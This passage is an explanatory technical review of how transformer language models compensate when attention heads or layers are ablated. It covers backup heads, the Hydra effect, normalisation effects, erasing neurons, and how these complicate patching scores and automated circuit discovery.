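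Normalisation explains little of the growth in the backup heads' effects. With the normalisation scale fixed at its clean value, the documented backups kept about 80% of that growth, and the ranking separated them from other heads better than before.

### Do backup heads switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the later heads were already opposing the earlier ones in the clean run, and that ablation only removes what they were opposing. The word "backup", by contrast, suggests a head that becomes active only when another head fails.

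Removing a component outright can't distinguish these two accounts, because it gives only one point besides the clean run. Ahmad and colleagues therefore vary the earlier component's signal by degrees. They use a number $\lambda$, which is 1 when the component has its clean value and −1 when it has its value on a matched prompt with the opposite answer. At 0, the component is halfway between the two. A later component that switches on should contribute a constant amount until the signal is weak enough, then rise. One that always responds in proportion should follow a straight line:

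$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $E$ is how much the later component supports the right answer, "own" is the part of $E$ that doesn't depend on the earlier component, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the link between the two components. If $\gamma$ is negative, the later component supports the answer more as the earlier signal weakens.

In the indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed a line of this kind, all with a negative $\gamma$. This is evidence against a switch in those seven heads, but not in the other three.

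A head can have a negative $\gamma$ without lowering the right answer in the clean run. The earlier example of a backup, $b = 2(1 - a)$, is also a straight line, with an "own" part of 2 and a $\gamma$ of −2, which cancel when $a = 1$. The backup contributes nothing in the clean run only because the head it backs up suppresses it. This agrees with *Copy Suppression*, which found that the Name Movers steer backup heads away from the name they are copying.

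So both erasure and backup behaviour can fit the same equation. Negative heads such as 10.7 are clear cases of erasure. The backup heads are closer to true backups, except that some already help in the clean run.

### Three heads, one task

The path patching scores came from one head at a time, while the knockout removed three heads together and used different replacement values, so the original 5% result doesn't directly compare an edge with a whole head. The second round of path patching and the later freezing test show that compensation occurs, but the gap between the first scores and the 5% doesn't measure its size.

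The 5% figure also doesn't measure the effect of ablating 9.9 alone. Head 9.6 could not respond to that ablation because it is in the same layer, but 10.0 could. In the joint knockout, 10.0 was fixed at its mean, so it could not compensate for the loss of 9.9.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the backup heads' response grew as the researchers removed more of the Name Movers, while matched random heads barely changed. Removing the Name Movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Separate ablations would therefore greatly underestimate how much the model relies on the two groups together.

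All these experiments use sentences in which only the subject's name repeats. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that also repeated the indirect object's name, the average logit difference fell to 1.23 and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time. The S-Inhibition Heads then attended to the repeated indirect object as well as the repeated subject. The 5% figure may not hold for such sentences, because the Name Movers receive different information.

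Evidence from other models is mixed. *Copy Suppression* searched the weights of GPT-2 Medium for the same mechanism, and the two clearest matches were among the three heads that most hurt performance on the indirect object task. In a separately trained version of GPT-2 small, one head lowered the correct name less after the Name Movers were removed. But unlike head 10.7, it had attended equally to the indirect object and the second mention of the subject in the clean run.

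Merullo and colleagues found a negative head in GPT-2 Medium, 19.1, that helps with the task because it lowers the score of the subject's name instead of the indirect object's. Path patching into its query showed that it relies on mostly different heads than the Name Movers do. A head like this can't compensate the way 10.7 does, because it doesn't lower the right answer's score.

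## How does the rest of the network respond when a head is removed?

The knockout of the Name Mover Heads involved one small model and one narrow task. Later studies removed heads and whole attention layers from larger models, on factual prompts and on ordinary text, and found that downstream components often partly compensate for the removal there too.

When a head is ablated, the network's weights stay the same, and the whole response takes place within one forward pass. Each later component applies its usual function to a changed input and so computes a different output. On the next run without the ablation, every output returns to its usual value. Researchers sometimes say that the network "reorganises" after an ablation, which can wrongly suggest that it relearns something.

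In many transformers the first component to respond is the MLP in the head's own layer, which reads the residual stream after the heads have added to it. Let $r$ be the stream that the MLP normally reads, $\eta$ the part of it that the ablation removes, and $g$ the normalisation followed by the MLP. Khemais writes the change in the MLP's output as

$$g(r - \eta) - g(r) = -Dg(r)\,\eta - R, \qquad \|R\| \le \Lambda \|\eta\|^2$$

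Here $Dg(r)$ is the matrix of slopes of $g$ at $r$, and $\Lambda$ limits how quickly those slopes change. If $\eta$ is small, the remainder $R$ is negligible and the MLP's response is proportional to the removed output. The weights and the prompt determine the slopes before anyone ablates the head. Depending on the signs of the slopes, the MLP's response can offset the loss or add to it.

### The Hydra effect

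McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect after the mythical monster that grew new heads whenever someone cut one off. They studied a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". At the last word of each prompt, they replaced the output of an entire attention layer with that layer's output on other prompts.

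Their metric was the logit of the model's top-ranked token minus the average logit over the vocabulary. Subtracting the average removes any shift shared equally by all the logits, since such a shift doesn't affect the probabilities.

McGrath and colleagues then compared every layer's direct contribution before and after the ablation. When they removed attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more, while the other attention layers barely changed. Many MLP layers had been lowering the top token's logit in the clean run, and they lowered it less once the attention layer stopped raising it.

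To measure the whole response, the researchers added up the changes in all the later layers. Let $A_l$ and $M_l$ be the direct contributions of attention layer $l$ and MLP layer $l$ in the clean run, and let a tilde mark their values after the ablation of attention layer $k$. Then

$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L} (\tilde A_l - A_l) + \sum_{l=k}^{L} (\tilde M_l - M_l)$$

The second sum starts at $k$ because the MLP in layer $k$ comes after that layer's attention. As an invented example, suppose the ablated layer had contributed 2.0 to the logit. After ablation, a later attention layer's contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.2, and a later MLP layer's rises from −1.0 to −0.3. The compensation is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, so the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2.0, and the later layers make up 70% of the loss.

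Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the loss. For each layer, McGrath and colleagues fitted a straight line relating its direct contribution on each prompt to the compensation after its removal. The slope was below 1 at every layer past layer 13, so ablation still lowered the logit on average. At layer 23, the line explained 92% of the variance in compensation. This 92% measures how predictable the compensation was across prompts, not how much of the loss the later layers restored.

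The relationship was weak at both ends of the network. The earliest layers contribute almost nothing directly to the logits, but removing them does a lot of damage because later layers depend on their output. The last layers have few components after them that could respond.

The source of the compensation also changed with depth. After ablations in early layers, much of the response came from later attention layers. By layer 22 the MLP response had become the better predictor. At layer 23, the clearest case in the paper, nearly all the compensation came from MLPs that erased less, although the name "Hydra effect" might suggest that another attention layer took over.

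Direct contributions also measure only what a layer adds to the logits. McGrath and colleagues note that the later attention layer might also replace information that other layers would have used. Testing this would require ablating several layers at once.

### Single heads on ordinary text

An attention layer contains many heads, so removing all of them is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda removed one head at a time and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. Their main experiment covered a million tokens from Pythia-1B's training data, and they ran similar tests on GPT-2, Llama and other Pythia models.

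They measure compensation as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. This difference includes any effect of the final normalisation, whereas the sum over layers in the Chinchilla study has no separate term for that effect.

Most heads make a large direct contribution on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged each head's compensation over the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution was highest. In every model family they tested, the rest of the network partly compensated for the removal of many heads in the later layers. On average, removing these heads still lowered the logit a little.

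Individual tokens vary a lot around these averages. In some cases, described earlier, the network overcompensated and removing a head improved the prediction. For head 20.14 of Pythia-410M, the size of the direct contribution barely predicted how far the logit would fall. Rushing and Nanda had expected cleaner results from single heads than from whole layers, but the results were still noisy.

The measure can also be negative for a helpful head. If a head directly contributed 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by 0.8, later components must have depended on the head and now contribute 0.3 less in total. Some components may compensate while others contribute less on the same token, and the measure gives only the net result. A value near zero therefore doesn't prove that nothing downstream changed.

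### How normalisation restores part of the logit

Some of the compensation comes from the final normalisation alone. Let $r$ be the final residual stream, $S$ the divisor (which is proportional to the stream's length), and $w$ the direction in the stream that raises the correct token's logit. Leaving out constant terms,

$$\text{logit} = \frac{r \cdot w}{S}$$

Now suppose that we ablate a head in the last layer of a Pythia model, where no other component can respond. The stream changes by $\Delta h$, and the divisor changes from $S$ to $S'$. The new logit is

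$$\text{logit}' = \frac{(r + \Delta h) \cdot w}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}\right), \qquad \Delta\text{DE} = \frac{\Delta h \cdot w}{S}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution, measured with the old divisor. Subtracting the old logit gives the formula from Rushing and Nanda that explained the sign reversals in last-layer heads.

Suppose the logit is 10, the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, and the head's direct contribution falls by 0.5. The new logit is 1.02 × (10 − 0.5) = 9.69. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, a compensation of 0.19, even though no other component's output changed.

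The divisor usually falls when a head is zeroed because the head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. If the rest of the stream has length 10 and the head adds a vector of length 0.5 in the same direction, the total length is 10.5. Zeroing the head reduces it to 10, so the ratio of the old length to the new is 1.05. If the head's output is at right angles to the rest, the total length is about 10.01 and the ratio is about 1.001.

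When a head strongly predicts the correct token, its output is more likely to be aligned with the rest of the residual stream, because other components are probably predicting the same token. Selecting the 2% of tokens where a head contributes most therefore makes the normalisation effect look larger than it is on typical tokens.

The replacement value also matters here. Rushing and Nanda measured the divisor for head 11.2 of Pythia-160M on its top 2% of tokens. The divisor fell on 90.66% of these tokens when the replacement came from other text, on 98.75% with a mean, and on 100% with zeros. Zeroing also removes the head's average output, which may be why it shortens the stream most consistently. For another last-layer head in that model, zeroing shortened the stream by about 5%. In GPT-2 small, zeroing changed the divisor more than the other replacements did for head 11.3, but all three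 had similar effects for another last-layer head.

To find out how much of the compensation comes from normalisation, Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in the later heads' and MLPs' direct contributions and attributed the rest to the divisor. They report a result of about 30%, which they describe as a share of the compensation in the introduction and discussion but calculate as a share of the head's direct contribution in the results and appendix.

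Thirty percent of a head's contribution is not the same as 30% of the compensation for its removal. Suppose a head contributes 1.0 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by 0.4, so the compensation is 0.6. Then 30% of the contribution is 0.3, which is half of the compensation, while 30% of the compensation is 0.18. The method described in the appendix supports reading the 30% figure as a share of the contribution.

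Even then, the figure is rough. The raw percentages included extreme values, so Rushing and Nanda capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 before averaging. An average of 30% could mean that normalisation offset about a third of the contribution on most tokens, or all of it on 30% of tokens and none on the rest. They treat the number as evidence that the effect exists, not as a precise estimate of its size.

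Work on newer models seems to give normalisation a much smaller role. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that it explains at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. However, their calculation concerns how much a new divisor could change one later component's contribution. If a neuron contributes −0.1 and the divisor falls by 5%, its contribution becomes about −0.105. Rescaling can't turn a negative contribution into a positive one, but they observed that change in many components.

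By contrast, the 30% figure includes the amplification of everything the other components had added to the logit. In the example above, amplifying a logit of 10 by 2% offset 40% of the loss from removing the head. Ahmad and colleagues also measured the difference between the logits for two answers, which amplification affects less. So normalisation can noticeably change a head's total effect on a single logit and still explain very little of the change in a particular later neuron.

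### MLP neurons that erase less

The Chinchilla experiments showed erasure in whole MLP layers, each of which contains thousands of neurons. Rushing and Nanda studied individual neurons by ablating Pythia-160M's head 10.11, a head with one MLP layer after it. They selected the tokens on which that layer compensated most and found the neuron that compensated most on each.

This neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the clean run and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole usually raised that logit in the clean run, so someone who measured only the layer's total contribution would miss the neurons that were erasing part of the head's output.

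A few neurons could account for a large share of the compensation. The final MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet in more than 40% of the selected cases a single neuron offset at least 10% of head 30.8's contribution. In GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, the neurons that compensated most were typically negative in the clean run, as we would expect if they were erasing. In Llama-7B, only the top neuron was negative on average.

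Rushing and Nanda ranked the neurons after seeing how each one changed, so the top neurons were bound to show increases. About 40% of the neurons in the layer had small changes that were large in total size but mostly cancelled each other, so the increases in the top neurons can sum to more than the compensation from the entire layer.

The neurons responsible also differed between prompts. For head 10.11, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda suggest a link to suppression neurons, which lower the probabilities of groups of related tokens. For instance, a neuron that suppressed the names of sports would respond to the loss of a head only where that head had been promoting one of those names. If so, a list of erasing neurons found on one set of prompts may be of little use on another.

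### Evidence from newer models

Khemais cites *Conditional Co-Ablation* for a finding about dormant backups "measured at scale on nine models". The paper uses nine models, but it tests its method against known backup heads only in GPT-2 small and runs a different test on the other eight.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* ranks heads by how much each head's ablation effect grows once a chosen set of other heads is removed. It measures the size of an effect as the variance of the changes in the logits, weighting each token by its probability in the clean run.

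The paper proves that no score based on a head's behaviour in the intact model can reliably find such backups. Its example is a network with output $q + (1-q)b$, where $q$ is the signal from the main heads and $b$ is the signal from a backup. While $q = 1$, changing $b$ has no effect and the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero, as it would be for a head with no role. Once $q = 0$, the backup supplies the entire output.

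On GPT-2 small, the paper also tested whether the heads it found helped to explain the model's response to losing the Name Mover Heads. It measured how much removing the Name Mover Heads lowered the logit difference, both in the full model and in a circuit with only selected heads active. With no backup heads in the circuit, the two drops differed by 0.47. Adding the eight highest-scoring heads reduced this gap to 0.24. The gap was 0.30 for the circuit that Wang and colleagues documented and 0.50 when random heads were added instead.

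The test on the other eight models concerned induction heads. In all eight, adding the highest-scoring heads to an incomplete set of induction heads worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the model's next induction heads in only five. This is evidence that the method can help complete a circuit in other models, but it doesn't show that those models contain heads that stay dormant until others fail.

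*Conditional Co-Ablation* also tested whether the score predicts how much each head compensates. It removed groups of heads with four kinds of role, then froze each remaining head in turn at its clean output and measured the extra damage. The score predicted this damage only weakly. The two were positively correlated in 11 of 12 experiments, but the average rank correlation was 0.123.

Ahmad and colleagues made more direct measurements on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which are newer than the models in the earlier experiments but still small compared with the largest systems in use. Each model had to judge whether a statement was true or false. The researchers paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted.

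In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. They then used the weights to find other components that promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "wrong", and measured how these components responded as the core's value moved towards its value on the opposite statement.

Of the 81 selected components that the core could affect, 68 responded reliably. As the core's support for the right answer weakened, 52 of them supported that answer more (or opposed it less), and 16 supported it less. One neuron in Gemma's layer 38 went from opposing the right answer in the clean run (a contribution of −2.1) to supporting it (+1.1) when the core took its value from the opposite statement. The 52 out of 81 figure doesn't apply to the whole network, because the researchers chose components whose outputs were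 related to truth and falsity.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted straight lines to three values of the core's signal and used them to predict the responses at two values in between. The typical error was 9% of a component's range. Such regularity is surprising after the noise that Rushing and Nanda found on ordinary text, and the paper suggests that the noise may come from the ablations. The effective strength of a replacement value $v$ is

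$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is midway between the neuron's values on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its value on the opposite statement minus its value on the original. As in the experiment on the indirect object circuit, 1 is the clean value and −1 is a complete swap.

Suppose a neuron has the value 3.0 on the original statement and 2.0 on the opposite one. Zeroing it gives $\lambda = 2(2.5 - 0)/(-1) = -5$, far beyond a complete swap. If the values are 3.0 and 1.0 instead, zeroing gives −2. The same ablation is therefore a much stronger intervention on the first pair than on the second. As a result, a later component could appear erratic even if it responds regularly.

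This may explain some of the variation between tokens, but Ahmad and colleagues tested only a true/false task. Their straight lines also held only for strengths between −1 and 1. The responses levelled off beyond a complete swap, so the lines can't be used to predict the effect of a strong zero ablation.

The same responses appeared in the base models, before the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The paper estimates how much of the lost support for the right answer the compensating components restored in three of the families:

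| Model family | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11–13% | 6–9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22–27% | 9–10% |
| Mistral-7B | 24–25% | 8–11% |

These shares are much smaller than the 70% in Chinchilla, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. The 70% measures the response of every later layer to the loss of a whole attention layer, while the figures in the table cover only some components, selected by the researchers, responding to changes in one or two neurons. The compensation also appears in the base models, so instruction tuning didn't create it.

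### Why do later components compensate?

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout causes this compensation, since a network that loses random parts of itself during training would benefit from spare components. However, DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model without dropout or any similar technique, and it still compensated strongly. McGrath and colleagues say this disproves the hypothesis. It shows that compensation can develop without dropout, but dropout may still have increased it in GPT-2 small. Testing this would require training the same model with and without dropout.

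McGrath and colleagues found the effect puzzling because a model in ordinary use never loses a layer, so protecting against that loss seems to waste parameters. They suggest that training might occasionally break a component by accident, which would favour networks that can cope with the damage. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is a conjecture.

The other explanations don't require compensation to have a purpose. Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, that the residual stream holds a draft of the final prediction and each layer reduces the remaining error. If an early head has already copied the right name, a later head with the same ability has little left to correct. When we remove the early head, the error remains and the later head corrects it.

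Two experiments by Rushing and Nanda support this idea. In GPT-2 Medium, they added the output of head 21.1 to the stream that the same head reads. The more they added, the less the head contributed, as we would expect if it writes less when the stream already contains its output. In GPT-2 small, they gave the Backup Name Mover Heads the residual stream that the Name Mover Heads normally read, and the backup heads began copying names. This intervention is equivalent to zeroing every component in between, so it could have side effects of its own.

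Other evidence doesn't fit iterative inference. Some heads contributed more when the researchers added the heads' own output to their input. The S-Inhibition Heads supply information that the Name Mover Heads need, rather than a draft answer that later heads improve. Rushing and Nanda also had the impression, which they didn't test systematically, that later components don't compensate for induction heads or for heads that attend to the previous token. Iterative inference may therefore describe tasks that many heads can do, but not tasks that require several steps in a fixed order.

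Compensation could also be a side effect of putting the network into a state that no real prompt produces. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that the models were deliberately repairing themselves, then found that part of the effect came from the normalisation. They warn that other cases may have equally uninteresting causes.

The true/false experiments are some evidence that this explanation is incomplete, because compensation appeared even when the core neurons had values they take on real prompts. But these values still conflicted with the rest of the network, which was processing the opposite statement, so the overall state was unusual.

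Ahmad and colleagues hold that later components were already opposing the earlier ones. This fits the erasing neurons and the negative heads well, but it doesn't cover normalisation, which can restore part of a logit without any opposing component. Also, a straight line describes how a component responds but doesn't explain why training produced that response.

Copy suppression explains the response of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, because lowering overly strong predictions is useful on ordinary text. Erasing MLPs might have a similar role, and McGrath and colleagues suggest that they may adjust the model's confidence. Neither mechanism explains why attention layer 20 of Chinchilla increased its support for the right token after layer 18 was removed. Iterative inference would explain that more naturally, but the experiments didn't identify which heads in layer 20 were responsible or what they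 were responding to.

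## How can the causes of a disagreement be told apart, and which score should be used?

Suppose replacing what a head sends directly to the logits has an effect of −2.0, while ablating the whole head has an effect of −0.4. Normalisation, MLPs, later heads and differences in how the researcher ran the two experiments could all contribute to the gap. To measure how much each contributes, we can ablate the head with everything after it frozen, then let one kind of component respond at a time.

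### Unfreezing one kind of component at a time

Both experiments first need to use the same prompts, metric, replacement value and token positions. Differences in position are easy to overlook. A path patching experiment may replace the head's output only at the last word, while an ablation replaces it at every word. The head's output at an earlier word can affect the prediction only through a later head that attends to that word, so the ablation includes routes that the edge score leaves out. If the disagreement disappears when the two set-ups match, the difference in set-up explains it.

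If a gap remains, we ablate the head four times. The first time, every later component keeps its clean output and the final normalisation keeps its clean divisor. We then let the normalisation recompute, then the MLPs as well, and finally the heads. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| What recomputes after the ablation | Effect | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2.0 | |
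| Normalisation | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| Normalisation and MLPs | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Normalisation, MLPs and heads | −0.4 | +0.7 |

The three changes sum to 1.6, which is the whole gap. Normalisation accounts for 0.3 of it, the MLPs for 0.6 and the later heads for 0.7.

Published scores correspond to different rows of this table. If the replacement value is zero, −2.0 is the head's direct contribution with its sign flipped. −1.7 is the head's edge to the output in a graph that treats each MLP as a separate node. Wang and colleagues froze the heads but recomputed the MLPs, so their method would give −1.1. Whole-head ablation gives −0.4. Rushing and Nanda compared the quantities in the first two rows to show that normalisation alone can restore part of a logit.

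Two checks catch many coding errors. The effect in the first row should equal the change in the head's direct contribution, which we can calculate from its old and new outputs without another run. McGrath and colleagues also note that an ablation can affect only later layers, so any change in an earlier component's output is a bug.

A change can also be negative: if later MLPs used the head's output, letting them recompute makes the damage worse. A positive change from the heads might then offset a negative one from the MLPs, so an edge score and an ablation can agree even when both changes are large. Changes can also cancel across prompts, which is a reason to look at individual prompts as well as the average.

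Once we know that later heads account for 0.7, we can look for the heads responsible by comparing each one's direct contribution before and after the ablation. We then freeze the head that changed most and repeat the ablation. If the effect goes from −0.4 to −0.9, that head's response was offsetting 0.5 of the damage.

When the edge leads to another head's query instead of the logits, we must start by changing only that edge. We then also change the sender's other edges, in groups, until its whole output has changed.

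### Why the shares depend on the order

In the table, we let the MLPs recompute before the heads. Suppose we let the heads recompute first instead, and the effect goes from −1.7 to −1.3. Letting the MLPs recompute as well must still take it to −0.4. The heads then account for 0.4 instead of 0.7, and the MLPs for 0.9 instead of 0.6.

The shares change because heads and MLPs respond to each other. For example, a head in layer 10 reads the output of the MLP in layer 9. The layer 10 head can respond only to the loss of the ablated head if that MLP is frozen, but it also responds to the MLP's new output if the MLP recomputes. In this example, 0.3 of the compensation needs both kinds of component to respond, and the procedure credits it to whichever kind we unfreeze second.

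Guo and colleagues found an example of this when they swapped the first MLP layer's output between factual prompts. Freezing the late layers removed 82% of the squared change. They attribute 17 percentage points of that to attention alone, 57 to the MLPs alone, and 8 to both. If these terms have their usual meaning, late attention accounts for 25 points when frozen first and 17 when frozen second.

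One solution is to report the range. Another is to average each share over all six possible orders, which takes eight runs, one for each combination of frozen and unfrozen components. This average, called the Shapley value in game theory, weights every order equally. Equal weighting is a convention for dividing up the joint part and doesn't establish where that part belongs.

### Redundancy or active compensation?

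To find out whether two heads can do the same job, we have to ablate them together. Suppose ablating head A has an effect of −0.4, ablating head B has an effect of −0.1, and ablating both has an effect of −1.8. The separate effects sum to −0.5, so the interaction is −1.3. With B already ablated, ablating A has an effect of −1.7 instead of −0.4. The two heads are redundant, because the model can do most of the task with either one.

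It is tempting to conclude that B steps in when A disappears. But two very different networks give exactly these results. In the first, A always outputs 1.7 and B always outputs 1.4. A later MLP adds up the two outputs but never contributes more than 1.8:

$$y = \min(a + b,\; 1.8)$$

In the second, both heads contribute directly to the logit difference, so $y = a + b$. A outputs 1.7, while B outputs 0.1 when A is present and 1.4 when A is missing.

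| | B never changes | B responds to A |
|---|---|---|
| B's output in the clean run | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| B's output after we ablate A | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Effect of ablating A | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Effect of ablating B | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Effect of ablating both | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Effect of ablating A with B frozen | −0.4 | −1.7 |

B actively compensates for the loss of A only in the second network. To distinguish the two networks, we check whether B's output changes when we ablate A. That change might be irrelevant to the answer, so we also freeze B at its clean output and ablate A again. If B was compensating, ablating A does more damage when B is frozen. Two heads in the same layer can be redundant but can't compensate for each other in this way.

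The interaction can also be positive. If A matters only because B uses its output, then removing A, removing B, and removing both might each have an effect of −1.0. The separate effects sum to −2.0, but the joint effect is −1.0, so the interaction is +1.0.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ran joint tests on the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. Using 1,000 pairs of prompts, they replaced heads' outputs at every position with the same heads' outputs on a sentence with three unrelated names. They count a drop in the logit difference as positive, so the −1.3 above would be +1.3 in their paper.

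Some backup heads contributed more to the logit difference once the Name Movers were removed. Ablating head 10.2 lowered the logit difference by 0.05 in the full model and by 0.31 without the Name Movers. Ablating 11.2 raised it by 0.36 in the full model but lowered it by 0.24 without them. However, 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, three of the four backup heads that most resemble Name Movers, had about the same effect in both cases. Wang and colleagues chose the backup heads by their direct effects, but the effects above are total effects, so a head can count as a backup on one measure and not on the other.

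The tests also confirmed that the effect of ablating the negative head 10.7 changes sign. Ablation raised the logit difference by 1.25 in the full model but lowered it by 0.27 without the Name Movers. In every pairing of an S-Inhibition Head with one of the earlier heads that help detect the repeated name, each head mattered less once the other was gone. This is the opposite of redundancy, and it is what we would expect if the S-Inhibition Heads use the earlier heads' output.

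### The interaction inside a single head's score

Khemais cites this paper and the one by Guo and colleagues as concurrent work on the gap between patching and ablation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that an interaction affects even a single head's patching score, because the score depends on which prompt the rest of the model is processing.

Let $F(p, h)$ be the logit difference when the model processes prompt $p$ and the head has the output it would produce on prompt $h$. Write $c$ for the clean prompt and $n$ for the counterfactual. Researchers can either replace the head's output in a clean run or restore it in a counterfactual run:

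$$\text{drop from replacing} = F(c, c) - F(c, n)$$

$$\text{gain from restoring} = F(n, c) - F(n, n)$$

Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the interaction as the first quantity minus the second. It would be zero if the head's contribution simply added to everything else.

Name Mover Head 9.9 has an interaction of −2.281, because it adds much less to the logit difference when the rest of the model is also processing the clean prompt. Restoring the head's clean output in a counterfactual run raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest gain of any head. Replacing its output in a clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranked twelfth out of 144 heads.

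Nine earlier heads that help to detect the repeated name had the opposite problem. Replacing their outputs in a clean run did enough damage to place all nine in the top 26. Restoring their outputs in a counterfactual run did almost nothing, and only one of the nine made the top 26 on that measure. This is because they depend on other heads that lack the information they need in a counterfactual run. A researcher who always restored outputs to avoid the interaction would find more of the Name Movers' role but miss much of the rest of the circuit.

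The paper gives an upper limit on the interaction:

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the head. The last factor is the curvature of the network after the head, which is zero if that part is linear. The interaction is therefore small if the prompts are very similar or the later network is close to linear.

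The rankings from replacing and restoring agreed more when the two prompts were more alike. Their correlation was 0.919 when the counterfactual only swapped the two names, but with three unrelated names it fell to 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium. The closer pair of prompts isn't always the better choice, though. With swapped names, replacement no longer placed any of the circuit's four induction heads in the top 26, because swapping the names barely affected the information those heads handle.

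Guo and colleagues vary the replacement value instead of the surrounding prompt. To compare swapping a component's output between prompts with zeroing it, they score each intervention by

$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - Y')^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where $Y$ is the clean logit difference and $Y'$ is the value after the intervention. They then subtract the score for zeroing from the score for swapping. A positive result means that wrong information does more harm than missing information, which suggests that the component carries content specific to the prompt. A negative result means that the model suffers more from the loss of the output than from the wrong content.

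The first MLP layer of GPT-2 small had a positive result (0.103) on factual prompts but a negative one on the indirect object task, where attention layers 9 and 10 had the clearest positive results. A component's role therefore depends on the task. Both interventions let later components respond, so the comparison shows what kind of information matters but not which route it takes. The comparison also squares the changes, so it can't distinguish a helpful component from a harmful one.

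### What a circuit can miss

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for faithfulness, which means that the circuit should perform about as well as the full model when they ablate everything outside it. It kept 87% of the logit difference. But a circuit can pass this test without including any backup heads, because the main heads are still working. They therefore also tested for completeness. For a set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$, they removed $K$ from both the circuit and the full model $M$, and compared the results:

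$$\text{incompleteness}(K) = \big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

Suppose a circuit and the full model both have a logit difference of 3.5. Removing one main head lowers the full model's logit difference only to 3.4, because a backup head responds, but lowers the circuit's to 0.5. The two matched before the removal but differ by 2.9 after it, and this difference is the circuit's incompleteness for this set.

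A complete circuit would have a low score for every $K$. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues searched for the sets with the highest scores. The highest they found was 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference. The faithfulness figure is also 87%, by coincidence. Even with eight backup heads, their circuit responds very differently from the full model to some knockouts. *Conditional Co-Ablation* narrowed a similar gap by choosing heads according to how much their importance increased after a knockout.

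Vaidyanathan and colleagues found another sign of interactions between the circuit and the rest of the model. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated, so whether those heads help or hurt depends on whether the circuit is intact.

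### Automated searches

Many methods search for circuits automatically, and redundancy affects them in different ways. ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, works backwards from the output and ablates each edge in turn. If the output barely changes, it removes the edge and tests the remaining edges without it.

Suppose two redundant edges have the same invented numbers as heads A and B, and the search keeps any edge whose removal lowers performance by at least 0.5. Scored separately, both edges fall below this threshold, but discarding both would lower performance by 1.8. ACDC avoids discarding both. If it tests edge A first, it removes A, which lowers performance by 0.4, then keeps B because removing B would now lower it by a further 1.4. If it tests B first, it keeps A. The order of testing determines which of two equally valid circuits the search finds, and neither circuit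 shows that the edges are redundant.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a similar outcome when the input varies. Circuit discovery can return circuits that differ in structure but do the same job, so a difference between two circuits doesn't prove that the model uses two mechanisms.

Edge attribution patching, which is faster than ACDC, applies the gradient estimate from attribution patching to edges. It multiplies the change in the sender's output by the slope of the metric with respect to the receiver's input. In the network whose MLP contributes at most 1.8, the clean input to that MLP is 3.1, so a small change to either head has no effect. The slope is therefore zero, and the method gives both edges a score of zero.

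A variant called EAP-IG averages the slope over steps between the clean and counterfactual states. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes it from the version that uses a single gradient. If both heads move to zero together, the slope is 1 for about 58% of the way, so the estimates are about −0.99 for A and −0.81 for B, which sum to the joint effect of −1.8. EAP-IG therefore detects both edges, but neither estimate is the effect of removing one edge alone.

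Many searches also sum an edge's scores over word positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can make an edge look irrelevant when it has a large positive effect at one position and a large negative effect at another. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, summing before taking absolute values changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% when only the sample of prompts changed. On another task, scoring each position separately produced circuits of similar faithfulness with far fewer edges.

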